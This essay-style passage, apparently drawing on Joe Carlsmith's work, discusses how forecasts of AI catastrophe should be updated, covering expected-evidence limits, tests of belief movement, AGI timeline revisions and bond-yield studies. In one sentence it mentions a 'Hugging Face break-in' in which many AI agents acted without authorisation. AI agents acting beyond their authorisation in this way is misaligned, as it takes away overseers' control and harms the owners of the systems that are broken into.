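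Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself about this earlier. His 5% estimate plausibly implied that the arguments for catastrophe would come to look wrong or confused as the evidence came in, and may even have implied that he was already close to the most worried he would ever think reasonable. He doubts he would have said either if asked.

### The waterfall and the car trip

Some people should expect to become more worried even though they think catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith credits two examples of this to Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher.

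Suppose someone is travelling down a river in a boat and is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them; otherwise they would survive. Their present probability of dying is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. They are 80% sure that they will find no sign after a mile, in which case their estimate will rise to 10%. If they do see the sign, it will drop to zero. So they expect to become more afraid of dying, even though they think they will probably survive.

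This is consistent with the principle of predicted improvement. Among all the cases in which the traveller survives, the estimate after one mile averages 7.8%, slightly less than 8%, because some of those travellers see the sign. But for those heading for a small waterfall, the estimate always rises to 10%, away from the truth. Hart and Rinott warn that this can happen whenever a hypothesis can be true in more than one way. An observer who knows only that the hypothesis is true can expect other people's probability for it to rise on average, but one who also knows in which way it is true may expect that probability to fall.

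In the second example, someone plans to leave on a long car trip at 3 pm, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. Suppose the drive carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident. In the morning, the probability of an accident on the trip is 0.09%. The driver can predict that it will rise to 0.1% by 3 pm if the trip is still on, then fall during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

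These examples work only if evidence about the final danger comes late. The traveller must learn whether there is a waterfall before learning how big it is. Suppose instead that, from a mile away, the traveller could hear a roar nine times out of ten if the waterfall was big and two times out of ten if it was small. After one mile there would be three possible results.

| What the traveller finds after one mile | Probability beforehand | New estimate of dying |
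|---|---|---|
| A sign that there is no waterfall | 20% | 0% |
| No sign, and no roar | 58.4% | 1.4% |
| No sign, and a roar | 21.6% | 33.3% |

The estimate would now have only a 22% chance of rising, compared with 80% when the traveller could hear nothing. With some early evidence about the danger itself, the traveller should again expect to grow calmer, as is normal for someone who thinks death is unlikely.

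Car accidents usually give little warning. A driver's estimate of the risk of a crash stays low for hours and then, in a crash or a near miss, jumps within a second. Some people worried about AI expect a catastrophe to be similar, with everything looking fine until shortly before the end. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers might behave this way, but he expects at least some clues and thinks people should look hard for them. Anyone who would raise their risk estimate on seeing such a clue also has to lower it a little when none appears.

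### Thinking advanced AI likely and catastrophe unlikely

Many people's views about AI resemble the traveller's view of the river. Someone might think that advanced AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2070, that it has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives, and that there is almost no danger if it doesn't. Their risk estimate is 7%. A long stall in AI progress would be the equivalent of the sign, and each strong release makes such a stall less likely. If releases raise the probability of advanced AI to 90%, the risk estimate will rise to 9%. It will reach 10% when advanced AI arrives, then fall if the systems turn out to be safe.

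This forecaster will probably become more worried, which is reasonable. But the whole predictable rise is only three percentage points, spread across every release between now and the arrival of advanced AI. If the forecaster adds one point after each of five on-trend releases, they will be at 12%, above the estimate they expected to hold when advanced AI arrived. They would need other evidence to justify this, such as systems behaving worse than expected.

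Carlsmith makes the same point about the river. A traveller who finds no sign and raises their estimated chance of dying to 50% is treating this stretch as much more worrying than the average one without a sign. If it looks just as they predicted, it is hard to see why their estimate would rise above 10%.

The waterfall argument also assumes that releases show how close advanced AI is but little about whether it will be safe. That assumption looks weaker after 2026, when developers published detailed tests of their models' behaviour and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a large group of agents could do without authorisation. Both provide imperfect evidence about later systems. Someone who thinks this evidence matters and thought catastrophe unlikely should have expected it to be mostly reassuring. Someone who thinks nothing about today's models bears on the final danger can still expect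 their risk estimate to rise gradually, but they cannot then treat the break-in as strong evidence of catastrophe or good test results as strong evidence of safety.

### Estimates with a deadline

An estimate with a deadline tends to fall as time passes. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and thinks the danger is the same in every year. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of getting through any five of them is the square root of 0.9, or 0.949. After five quiet years, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining five is therefore

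1 − √0.9 ≈ 5.1%

At the same constant rate, the estimate would be 8.1% after two quiet years and 2.1% after eight.

At the start, the forecaster can be about 95% sure that their estimate will have fallen to 5.1% after five years. There is also about a 5% chance that catastrophe will have happened by then, in which case the estimate will be 100%. The average is 0.949 × 5.1% + 0.051 × 100%, which comes to the original 10%. Lowering the estimate on the first day because it will probably fall later would ignore the chance that it rises to 100%.

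The estimate in this example falls because less time remains, not because the forecaster has learned anything about how dangerous a typical year is. If the question always covered the next ten years, the answer would stay at 10%. A forecaster who was unsure of the yearly rate should also lower their estimate of it after a quiet year, because quiet years are more likely when the rate is low.

The calculation also depends on the danger being spread evenly. If *e* is the part of the estimate that the forecaster had assigned to the quiet period, the new estimate is

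(r − e) / (1 − e)

If *r* is 10% and the first five years carried half the danger, getting through them without a catastrophe lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the forecaster thought no system could cause a catastrophe in those years, *e* is zero and the estimate stays at 10%. People who expect advanced AI to arrive late in the period should lower their estimates very little when the years before it pass without a catastrophe.

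Releases and quiet periods can also offset each other. Suppose a forecaster's 10% estimate of catastrophe includes one percentage point for the coming year. If the year passes without catastrophe, the estimate falls to 9.1%. If a strong release in the same year has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the estimate rises to 9.9%. A nearly constant estimate therefore doesn't show that the forecaster has ignored the news.

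### The limit on a predictable rise

As noted earlier, a single event with probability *p* can multiply an estimate by at most 1/*p*. A similar limit applies to all future evidence together. The chance that an estimate will ever reach *x* times its present value is at most 1/*x*. This is Ville's inequality.

A forecaster whose risk estimate is 10% should expect at most a one-in-five chance that it will ever reach 50%. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, so it is worth $10 at that estimate. Someone buys it for $10 and plans to sell if its value ever reaches $50, and otherwise to keep it until the question is settled. If *m* is the chance that the value reaches $50, the plan brings in at least *m* × $50 on average. But the ticket's expected later value always equals its present value, so no rule about when to sell can bring in more than $10 on average. Therefore *m* × 50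 ≤ 10, and *m* is at most one in five.

The same steps work for any numbers. If the present estimate is *r* and the target is *x* times as high, then

m × x × r ≤ r, so m ≤ 1/x

A forecaster whose estimate is 1% can therefore give at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 2%, a 10% chance to it ever reaching 10%, and a 2% chance to it ever reaching 50%. These limits include brief peaks that the forecaster later reverses, and they apply whatever causes the change, from a new model to a conversation with a friend.

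The waterfall example reaches this limit exactly. A rise from 8% to 10% is a factor of 1.25, and 1/1.25 is 80%, the probability the traveller gave to finding no sign. The car trip also reaches it, since the estimate had a 90% chance of rising from 0.09% to 0.1%. In both cases the only alternative is a drop to zero. If the alternative were a smaller drop, a rise of the same size would be less likely.

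A forecaster whose risk estimate is already low can be nearly certain that it will fall sharply, but not that it will rise sharply. For example, a fall from 10% to 1% raises the probability of safety from 90% to 99%, a factor of only 1.1, so the limit allows up to a 91% chance of such a fall.

If catastrophe is coming, a forecaster's estimate is unlikely to fall from 10% to 1%. By Hart and Rinott's formula, an estimate of 1% is then only a tenth as likely as the forecaster, starting at 10%, would have predicted without knowing the outcome. The chance of the estimate ever falling that far is therefore at most one in ten. Francetich and Kreps likewise show that there is a limit to how far evidence can mislead a consistent reasoner on average, regardless of how the pieces of evidence are related.

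The limit on a rise applies to changes that the forecaster would accept as learning. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board. They shouldn't raise it in advance, because the later estimate will be worse than the present one. Carlsmith does trust his later self's judgment of AI, whether it makes him more worried or less. If he meets an advanced system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he would take that as a sign that he had been too worried before.

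### Very small and very large estimates

The limit is strictest for people with extreme views. Carlsmith applies it to Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. Someone who holds that estimate can assign at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%, because 0.2% is 10,000 times as high. The table shows what the same estimate implies about other possible changes.

| Later estimate | Multiple of 0.00002% | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching it |
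|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The first of these changes is negligible in percentage points, but it is a tenfold rise, and the person should have been at least 90% sure that a tenfold rise would never happen. A rise that would be trivial for an estimate of 10% can therefore be very surprising for an estimate this low.

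A person could consistently estimate the risk at 0.00002%, but they would need to be extraordinarily sure of their argument as well as its conclusion. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that someone will find an error in the argument, and that they would then put the risk at 0.1%. That possibility alone contributes 0.001% to their present estimate, which is 50 times their original figure. An argument about an unprecedented technology would have to be unusually good to have less than a 1% chance of containing such an error.

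Carlsmith extends his argument about peer review to people who once said they would keep their risk estimates below 1% until experts began to worry. He argues that they should have asked themselves how likely experts were to begin worrying.

The same limit applies to the probability of survival for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% puts survival at 0.01%. Dropping to 99% would raise their estimate of survival to 1%, a hundredfold increase, so they can expect at most a 1% chance of ever becoming that hopeful. Carlsmith doubts that people with such estimates are really so sure that nothing will ever encourage them.

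A deadline makes this easier to test. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 99%, at a constant rate. The chance of surviving all ten years is 1%, so the chance of surviving the first five is the square root of 0.01, or 10%. If those five years pass without catastrophe, the person should lower their estimate to 90%. Their chance of surviving the full ten years has then risen from 1% to 10%, a change they gave a 10% chance of happening at the start. Someone still at 99% after five years must explain why those years didn't lower their estimate, for example because they had always expected the danger to come near the end.

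## Checking a record of estimates across many releases

A forecaster whose risk estimate rises from 10% to 30% after a release has not necessarily made a mistake. The limit on predictable rises allows someone at 10% up to a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and this may be one of those cases. To fault the update, an outsider would need to know how probable the forecaster had thought the news was, and few people write that down.

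A long series of estimates is easier to judge than a single estimate. Any one rise could be bad luck, but rises and falls should balance over many releases. An outsider can check whether they do without deciding what the right estimate would have been.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021). They compare how much a person's probabilities have moved with how much more certain the person has become. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *q* as *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a series of probabilities for one event, so a change of ten percentage points (0.1) adds 0.01.

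For a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities are consistent and who revises them by Bayes's rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from *q* to *q′* and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(q′ − q)² − [q(1 − q) − q′(1 − q′)] = (2q − 1)(q − q′)

The average of *q′* is *q* by conservation of expected evidence, so the right-hand side averages zero. Every later change also averages zero, and therefore so does their sum.

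Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Estimate of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. No single row has a movement of 3/16, so we can't conclude anything from one record that differs from the average.

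The right-hand side of the equation is positive whenever an estimate moves towards 50%, as it does when someone with a low estimate of AI risk grows more worried. For example, suppose someone at 5% expects either to jump to 25% or to drop to zero. The jump must have a one-in-five chance for the expected estimate to stay at 5%. It adds 0.04 of movement and increases uncertainty by 0.14, so movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is 0.18. The drop adds 0.0025 of movement and reduces uncertainty by 0.0475, so the difference is −0.045. Weighted by their chances, the two differences cancel, since 0.2 × 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.045 are both 0.036. If such jumps happen more than a fifth of the time across many questions, the record shows too much movement.

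The rule also limits how often forecasters should expect to change their minds. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 20%. Her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and this is the total movement she should expect before the question is settled. Suppose she moves to 30% after an impressive release, back to 20% after a dull one, and so on. Each ten-point change adds 0.01 of movement, so sixteen of them add up to 0.16. She is then back at 20%, as uncertain as when she started, so she should expect another 0.16 of movement.

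Her record is suspicious, but the total movement alone is weak evidence against her. Anyone who reaches this point can expect a lifetime total movement of 0.32, twice the original expectation, so the chance of reaching this point is at most one half.

The regular pattern of her swings is stronger evidence. A reader worked out a bound on their probability in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. A rise from 20% to 30% has a chance of at most 20/30, or 2/3. A fall from 30% to 20% raises the probability of safety from 70% to 80%, so its chance is at most 7/8. One round trip therefore has a chance of at most 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, or 58%. Eight round trips, which make up the sixteen swings, have a chance of at most 1.3%, and ten have a chance of less than half a percent. The bound applies as long as she keeps crossing from 20% or below to 30% or above and back.

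### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single record would be very improbable for a coherent forecaster. If the first estimate was 50%, total movement can average at most 0.25, so it can exceed 5 no more than 5% of the time. Two tighter arguments lower this cut-off to 2.69 and about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true figure is nearer 1.31.

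For a first estimate of 20%, the formula that gave 2.69 gives a cut-off of about 2.2, which a forecaster would reach after about 220 swings of ten points. Hardly anyone has published that many estimates of AI risk, so a single record can fail this test only if it is extremely erratic.

Little movement in a single record of estimates cannot show that the forecaster reasoned badly. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. An observer's confidence that he will win rises slightly each day he avoids one. If he wins, the observer has reasoned perfectly, even though her confidence went from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

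A more sensitive version of the test divides the average movement across many records by their average fall in uncertainty. The result should be close to 1. Augenblick and Rabin applied this version to three sets of probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| The baseball website Fangraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
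| The betting market Betfair, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers moved their estimates 20% more than their growing certainty justified. Random reporting errors also create extra movement, but they would have had to be implausibly large to explain the result. The excess seems to be partly a personal trait. Among people who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

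By contrast, the probabilities from Fangraphs' algorithm, which estimates a team's chance of winning from the results of similar past games, moved slightly too little. Betfair's prices came closest to the rule. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the ratio fell to 1.01.

The volunteers' pattern could come from reading too much into each new piece of evidence or from giving too little weight to what they already knew. Someone who judges every AI release as though it were the first has the second habit. Underreacting to news or clinging to a first opinion would tend to produce too little movement instead. Whether the ratio is above or below 1, it cannot show on its own which habit is responsible.

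This version of the test is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the records contain a total movement of at least 3, which would take 300 ten-point changes. Combining the records of a hundred forecasters would supply enough movement, but they would all be estimating the same event and reacting to the same releases. If all of them became more worried after GPT-4, that would be much closer to one observation than to a hundred. The volunteers, by contrast, forecast 291 different events. Forecasters who want to know whether they overreact to AI news would learn more from their forecasts on many short-term questions, such as benchmark scores, than from their estimates of catastrophe.

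Squared changes also make large proportional changes in small estimates look trivial. A sceptic who swings between 0.01% and 0.1% would need more than 120 swings to use up the initial uncertainty. Yet each tenfold rise has a chance of at most 10%, so three of them have a chance of at most one in a thousand. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the equality also holds if one measures movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence and uncertainty by entropy, the average Shannon surprise of the answer. On that scale, the sceptic's first rise adds 0.0020 bits of movement, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.0015 bits. For low estimates, this version or the limit on proportional rises is a better check than squared changes.

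A record can pass every version of the test and still be badly wrong, because the test only checks whether changes in the estimate are consistent with each other. It can't show whether the forecaster noticed the evidence. Someone who never reads about AI and stays at 3% for ten years would pass, since their record has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

### Revisions that predict further revisions

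Another way to check a record is to test whether earlier revisions predict later ones. William Nordhaus argued in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) that they should not. If a rise in the estimate this month makes another rise likely next month, and the chance of a larger fall doesn't balance it, the forecaster should have raised the estimate further this month.

If a forecaster's estimate tends to keep rising after it first rises, that suggests the forecaster is taking in news too slowly, whereas if it tends to fall after rising, that suggests the forecaster overreacted and then corrected. Nordhaus found mostly slow updating in the economic and energy forecasts he examined.

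Forecasters may also revise their published estimates more slowly than their private ones. Paul Christiano (2018) argues that people protect their credibility by avoiding revisions that contradict their past estimates. A public figure who has privately gone from 5% to 30% may announce 10%, then 15%, then 20%. The published record would then fail Nordhaus's test even if the private estimates would have passed.

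Evidence from forecasting tournaments might seem to support such small steps. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) examines a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world events. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled forecasters tended to make large, rare ones or repeat their first judgment.

Small changes are compatible with Nordhaus's rule as long as nobody can predict the direction of the next one from the last. An accurate forecaster who reads the news daily will make many small changes because most days bring little news. Someone who spreads one large change over six months also makes small changes, but all of them after the first are predictable. The tournament result is also a correlation between habits and skill, so it doesn't justify moving only one point after a release that the forecaster had thought almost impossible.

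The best test depends on the suspected mistake. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who overreact to every signal. With 100 records, the movement test detected this error 62% of the time, while a test for links between successive changes detected it 14% of the time. They expect the second test to do better when people overreact and then correct themselves in the next period.

They also simulated people who reasoned perfectly but started from an estimate of 60% when the correct figure was 50%. The movement test almost never detected this error, while checking whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. This error is the closest to the one Carlsmith suspects in his own 5% estimate, which is that he started too low. For a forecaster with the same worry, the simplest check is therefore the most useful. It consists of adding up all the changes across many questions to see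 whether they tend to go in one direction.

Estimates of human extinction are also harder to check because people can inspect them only if extinction has not happened. The surviving records leave out every case in which the estimate would have gone to 100%. Estimates with a deadline should therefore tend to fall slightly in these records, as they do when a quiet year passes. A record that shows no such tendency may already contain too many rises, unless the forecaster had expected the danger to come late or received bad news that offset the quiet years.

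### Forecast dates for advanced AI

Forecasters of advanced AI often publish a median year, by which they think it has an even chance of arriving. The rule applies to probabilities and means but not to medians, so a median that keeps moving in one direction is not necessarily a sign of error.

Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within seven years is 52%, so her median is the seventh year. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, she faces the same yearly odds as before, so her median moves to the eighth year. She was 90% sure that this would happen and had no reason to adjust her median in advance. Her mean, however, does obey the rule. It starts at the tenth year, then moves to the eleventh if the AI doesn't arrive in the first year and to the first if it does. The average of these, weighted by their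 probabilities, is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.

News can have the same effect as the passing of time. Someone might give a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050, for a median of 2030 and a mean of 2038. A new result is equally likely to raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%. The median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2050, so it can only move later. The mean will become either 2034 or 2042, and the average of those two is 2038.

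The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates in both directions within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the scenario came out in April 2025. By late 2025 he was saying around 2030. The group moved its dates earlier in 2026, though only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

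A reasonable median forecast can still move, so the shift to 2030 does not prove that the earlier forecast was bad, as some critics claim. Part of the shift could come from the months that had passed without AGI. The later reversal is also evidence against a steady drift in one direction. But two or three changes are too few to show that the forecasters weighed the news correctly.

The size of a revision is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the forecaster's possible dates were spread. Augenblick and Rabin prove that some coherent forecaster could be almost certain to produce any given series of mean forecasts, because a tiny chance of an extreme value can balance the swings. For means, expected movement (the sum of squared revisions) equals the expected fall in variance. A two-year revision adds 4 to movement, which is 4% of the initial variance if the possible dates have a standard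 deviation of ten years, and all of it if the standard deviation is two years.

Forecasters are easier to judge when they give the probability of AGI by a fixed date, as Greenblatt did when he revised his figures after GPT-5. Every test in this section then applies directly.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, offers both kinds of record. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares its forecasts before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which a leading company released a major model. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier for 17 of these dates and later for 13. If both directions were equally likely each time, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. The split gives no sign that a reader could have predicted the direction from the fact of a release alone, although some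 of the periods overlap and the forecasts are medians.

On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI of human-level intelligence will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. This looks like the pattern Carlsmith warns about, since even the releases that pushed the median date later tended to raise the probability.

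The rise could be consistent with coherent forecasting because the Metaculus probability started high. It was consistently above 95% by the autumn of 2023, and a coherent forecaster at 70% can give a 74% chance to reaching 95%. A rise of the same number of points in an estimate of catastrophe that started at 5% would be much harder to justify. The Metaculus probability also rose steeply and almost continuously in the first half of 2022. Such a run may mean that people were taking in news slowly, but one run on one question is too little evidence to be sure.

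Surveys of experts are even harder to treat as a record, because the respondents often change between surveys. The group that answered both before and after the laboratory trial is a better case, but the square of the fall in its median was only one millionth, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.003. The individual answers would be more informative than the median.

### The reversal of late 2025

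Public opinion about AI changed much faster than measured progress at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that many people in the industry were pessimistic in October. AI agents seemed too unreliable to use, and the public saw GPT-5 as a failure even though it was on trend. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared the new tools to alien technology.

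Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. In December, tens of thousands of programmers who used it through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reported that they could finally leave an agent to finish a substantial project. Wiblin was surprised too and later wondered why. Since September 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster than before, and it kept rising at that rate while opinion swung.

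The swing may have been rational, since steady progress can make a tool useful quite suddenly. Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a long task became quicker than doing it. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task 22% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A programmer who tried both agents would have noticed this jump in usefulness, which was hard to see in the index.

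But they mostly learned how useful coding agents were. To conclude that AGI was much closer, they also needed to think that the new agents were unlikely if AGI was far away. Wiblin notes that companies had made coding their first priority and tend to improve quickly at whatever they focus on. This makes good coding agents less surprising whether AGI is near or far, and so weaker evidence about AGI. Karpathy's two statements do not show a revised date, because the second was about how programming had changed.

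When a forecaster has revised a probability, how often it swings matters more than how far. Suppose someone put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% in early 2025, 25% that October and 40% again the following January. If the estimates are calibrated, the fall has a chance of at most 60/75 and the rise a chance of at most 25/40. The round trip therefore has a chance of at most one half, which is unremarkable, but five such round trips would have a chance of at most about 3%.

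Wiblin says that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, partly independently of the technology, and he calls the latest enthusiasm the third big wave. Different people may be talking in each wave, so these swings don't show how any one person's estimate changed. But anyone whose own estimate has moved with every swing has reason to discount the next one.

### Bond yields around AI releases

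Investors reveal something about their expectations through the prices they pay, even if they never state a probability. Andrews and Farboodi looked for beliefs about AI in the prices of US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and the yield falls when the price rises.

In the simplest economic theory, yields should rise if investors come to expect either much faster growth or human extinction, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be richer or don't expect to survive. But greater uncertainty about the future may push yields down, because people save more as a precaution.

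A price, like a risk estimate, should change only in response to the unexpected part of a release. If investors are 80% sure that a coming model will be strong, and a bond will be worth $60 if it is and $58 if it is not, the bond already sells for about $59.60. A strong model raises the price by only 40 cents, while a weak one lowers it by $1.60. If the price does not change, investors may have foreseen the news rather than thought it unimportant.

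The first version of the study covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi found that the typical fall in yields was more than a tenth of a percentage point at most maturities, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. By July 2026 they had extended the study to the 30 release dates described above, and yields still fell around the releases. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

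To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time. When they extended the period to 30 trading days on each side, the figure rose to 13%, which is not strong evidence. The result did not depend on any one release, including GPT-4's, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

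The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that moved Metaculus's median date earlier, and yields did not clearly change around the other 13. This supports the idea that investors responded to the news in a release rather than to the event itself. It is still odd that yields did not clearly rise around the other 13, since disappointing news should have raised them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news about AI, because the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them too.

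The direction is hard to interpret. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, or did some of both. "Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and an economy without scarcity, because a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case. Taken literally, this could mean that releases made investors less worried about catastrophe, but the researchers consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations. For example, good news about AI may enrich people who save most of their gains, or make government debt look safer.

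A consistent fall is also hard to reconcile with well-informed investors. If yields usually fall around releases, traders could profit by buying bonds beforehand, and their buying should remove the pattern. Investors may have been surprised in the same direction many times in three years, but each additional fall makes that less believable.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, bringing the sample to 47. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. For all the models together, the change was close to zero, as one would expect if investors had no consistent bias about AI releases.

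His result leaves a different puzzle, which is why open and closed models would move yields in opposite directions when they use similar technology. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's finding. His data ended in August 2025, and both studies rely on a few dozen overlapping periods in which much else happened to the economy. The studies provide some evidence that investors pay attention to AI releases, but not enough for a forecaster to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe.

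## When a foreseen release still changes one's mind

Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the next model would be about as capable as it turned out to be. Her risk estimate was 10%, so under the limit on a rise, the model's capability can raise it to about 11% at most. After an evening using the model, she finds that her estimate is closer to 30%. Neither the developer's conduct nor the public reaction surprised her, so they cannot explain the jump.

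Her old estimate may have left out something she already knew, in which case 30% could be the better number. Or she may just be temporarily frightened, and should stay near 11%. Or evidence may have been building up for months without her noticing, and the release only prompted her to add it up. These explanations justify different estimates, but they feel much the same to her.

### Felt and reasoned belief

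Carlsmith is mainly concerned with things people know but fail to take into account. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he read the arguments and took them seriously, but still could not picture the danger. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he asked someone how to imagine an AI killing people and was told "whirling knives". In his terms, the arguments had convinced his head, but his gut still expected life to continue as normal.

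For years he took his gut feeling of doubt as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He still thinks that people who profess a belief without feeling it or acting on it should ask why. But he came to trust his gut less about things that are probable and unlike anything he sees around him. Young men leaving for a war might have said that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die, and the trenches still shocked them. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a diagnosis that gives them months to live feels like a discovery, so a gut feeling that they won't die is weak evidence.

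He later noticed the same mistake in his gut reactions to AI. When he first spoke aloud to a fairly capable system and heard a human-sounding voice reply, he felt himself update, although he had already talked to Siri and could easily have imagined a cleverer version. When he described such moments to Trevor Levin, Levin suggested the phrase "noticing your non-confusion". People notice their confusion when the facts do not fit their beliefs, but in these cases the facts do fit, and the person may even have predicted them aloud. If the person still feels surprised, their gut reaction probably failed to reflect something they already knew.

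The forecaster at 30% can test for this by writing out her reasons for the new figure and crossing out anything she could not have written a year ago. If she crosses out nothing, she got no new reasons from the model. She then has to ask whether she gave those reasons their proper weight when she arrived at 10%. If she ignored them, her old estimate was too low. If she did weigh them, she is now counting them twice because the experience was vivid.

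By this test, Carlsmith's 5% was an omission. It implied a risk of about 8% if the necessary systems arrived, which he thought 65% likely, and he needed no new model to see that 8% was too low. If he had expected to estimate the risk at 20% once such systems existed, his overall estimate would have been at least 13%. For an overall estimate of 10%, double his 5%, he would have needed to expect only about 15% once they existed.

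He suggests doing the same now for other questions. He thinks AI systems will probably have charming human avatars one day and argue for their own sentience as convincingly as a person would. Anyone who expects to take AI sentience much more seriously then should work out today whether an avatar is evidence of sentience.

### Whether to trust the later self

In Carlsmith's bet on GPT-6, a person agrees to sell a ticket for $30 that she will later value at $50. Carlsmith uses the bet to show that her earlier estimate of 20% was a mistake, but the bet alone cannot show which estimate was wrong. If her later estimate of 50% comes from panic, selling at $30 was sensible, and her mistake would be to buy the ticket back.

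A bookmaker can profit without knowing which it is. He buys the ticket from her for $30, waits for her to become alarmed, and sells it back to her for $50, so she loses $20 whether or not the catastrophe happens. If she is already 80% sure that she will react this way, he can also offer a side bet that pays her $4 if she does and costs her $16 if she does not. The side bet is fair by her own odds, but with it she loses $16 whatever happens.

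The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a scheme of this kind in 1984 to defend a principle he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it in nearly this form:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Reflection in its original form says that, on the supposition that a person will later give a claim A a probability of *r*, she should give A a probability of *r* now. Her present estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Reflection applies to any change in her estimate, while conservation of expected evidence applies only to changes that come from learning.

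Critics soon found foreseeable changes of mind that nobody should adopt in advance. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require someone who is certain to take it before tomorrow to be 99% sure today. William Talbott's example is a person eating spaghetti who will one day forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require her to give a 10% probability to its being spaghetti, even with the plate in front of her. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes someone who knows that he cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and also knows that after ten drinks he will be sure he can. Carlsmith's nervous flyer is a similar case, because her fear on boarding is not evidence about the aeroplane.

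Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of these stories resembled that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would rob him of his judgment. He then defended a more general account of opinion that did not rely on bets. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, argued that the principle is less strange than it looks when properly interpreted. According to Briggs, they take it to describe "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. Most people, unlike Joe, know of faults that bias their judgment in one direction, and it is hard to see why admitting this should count against them.

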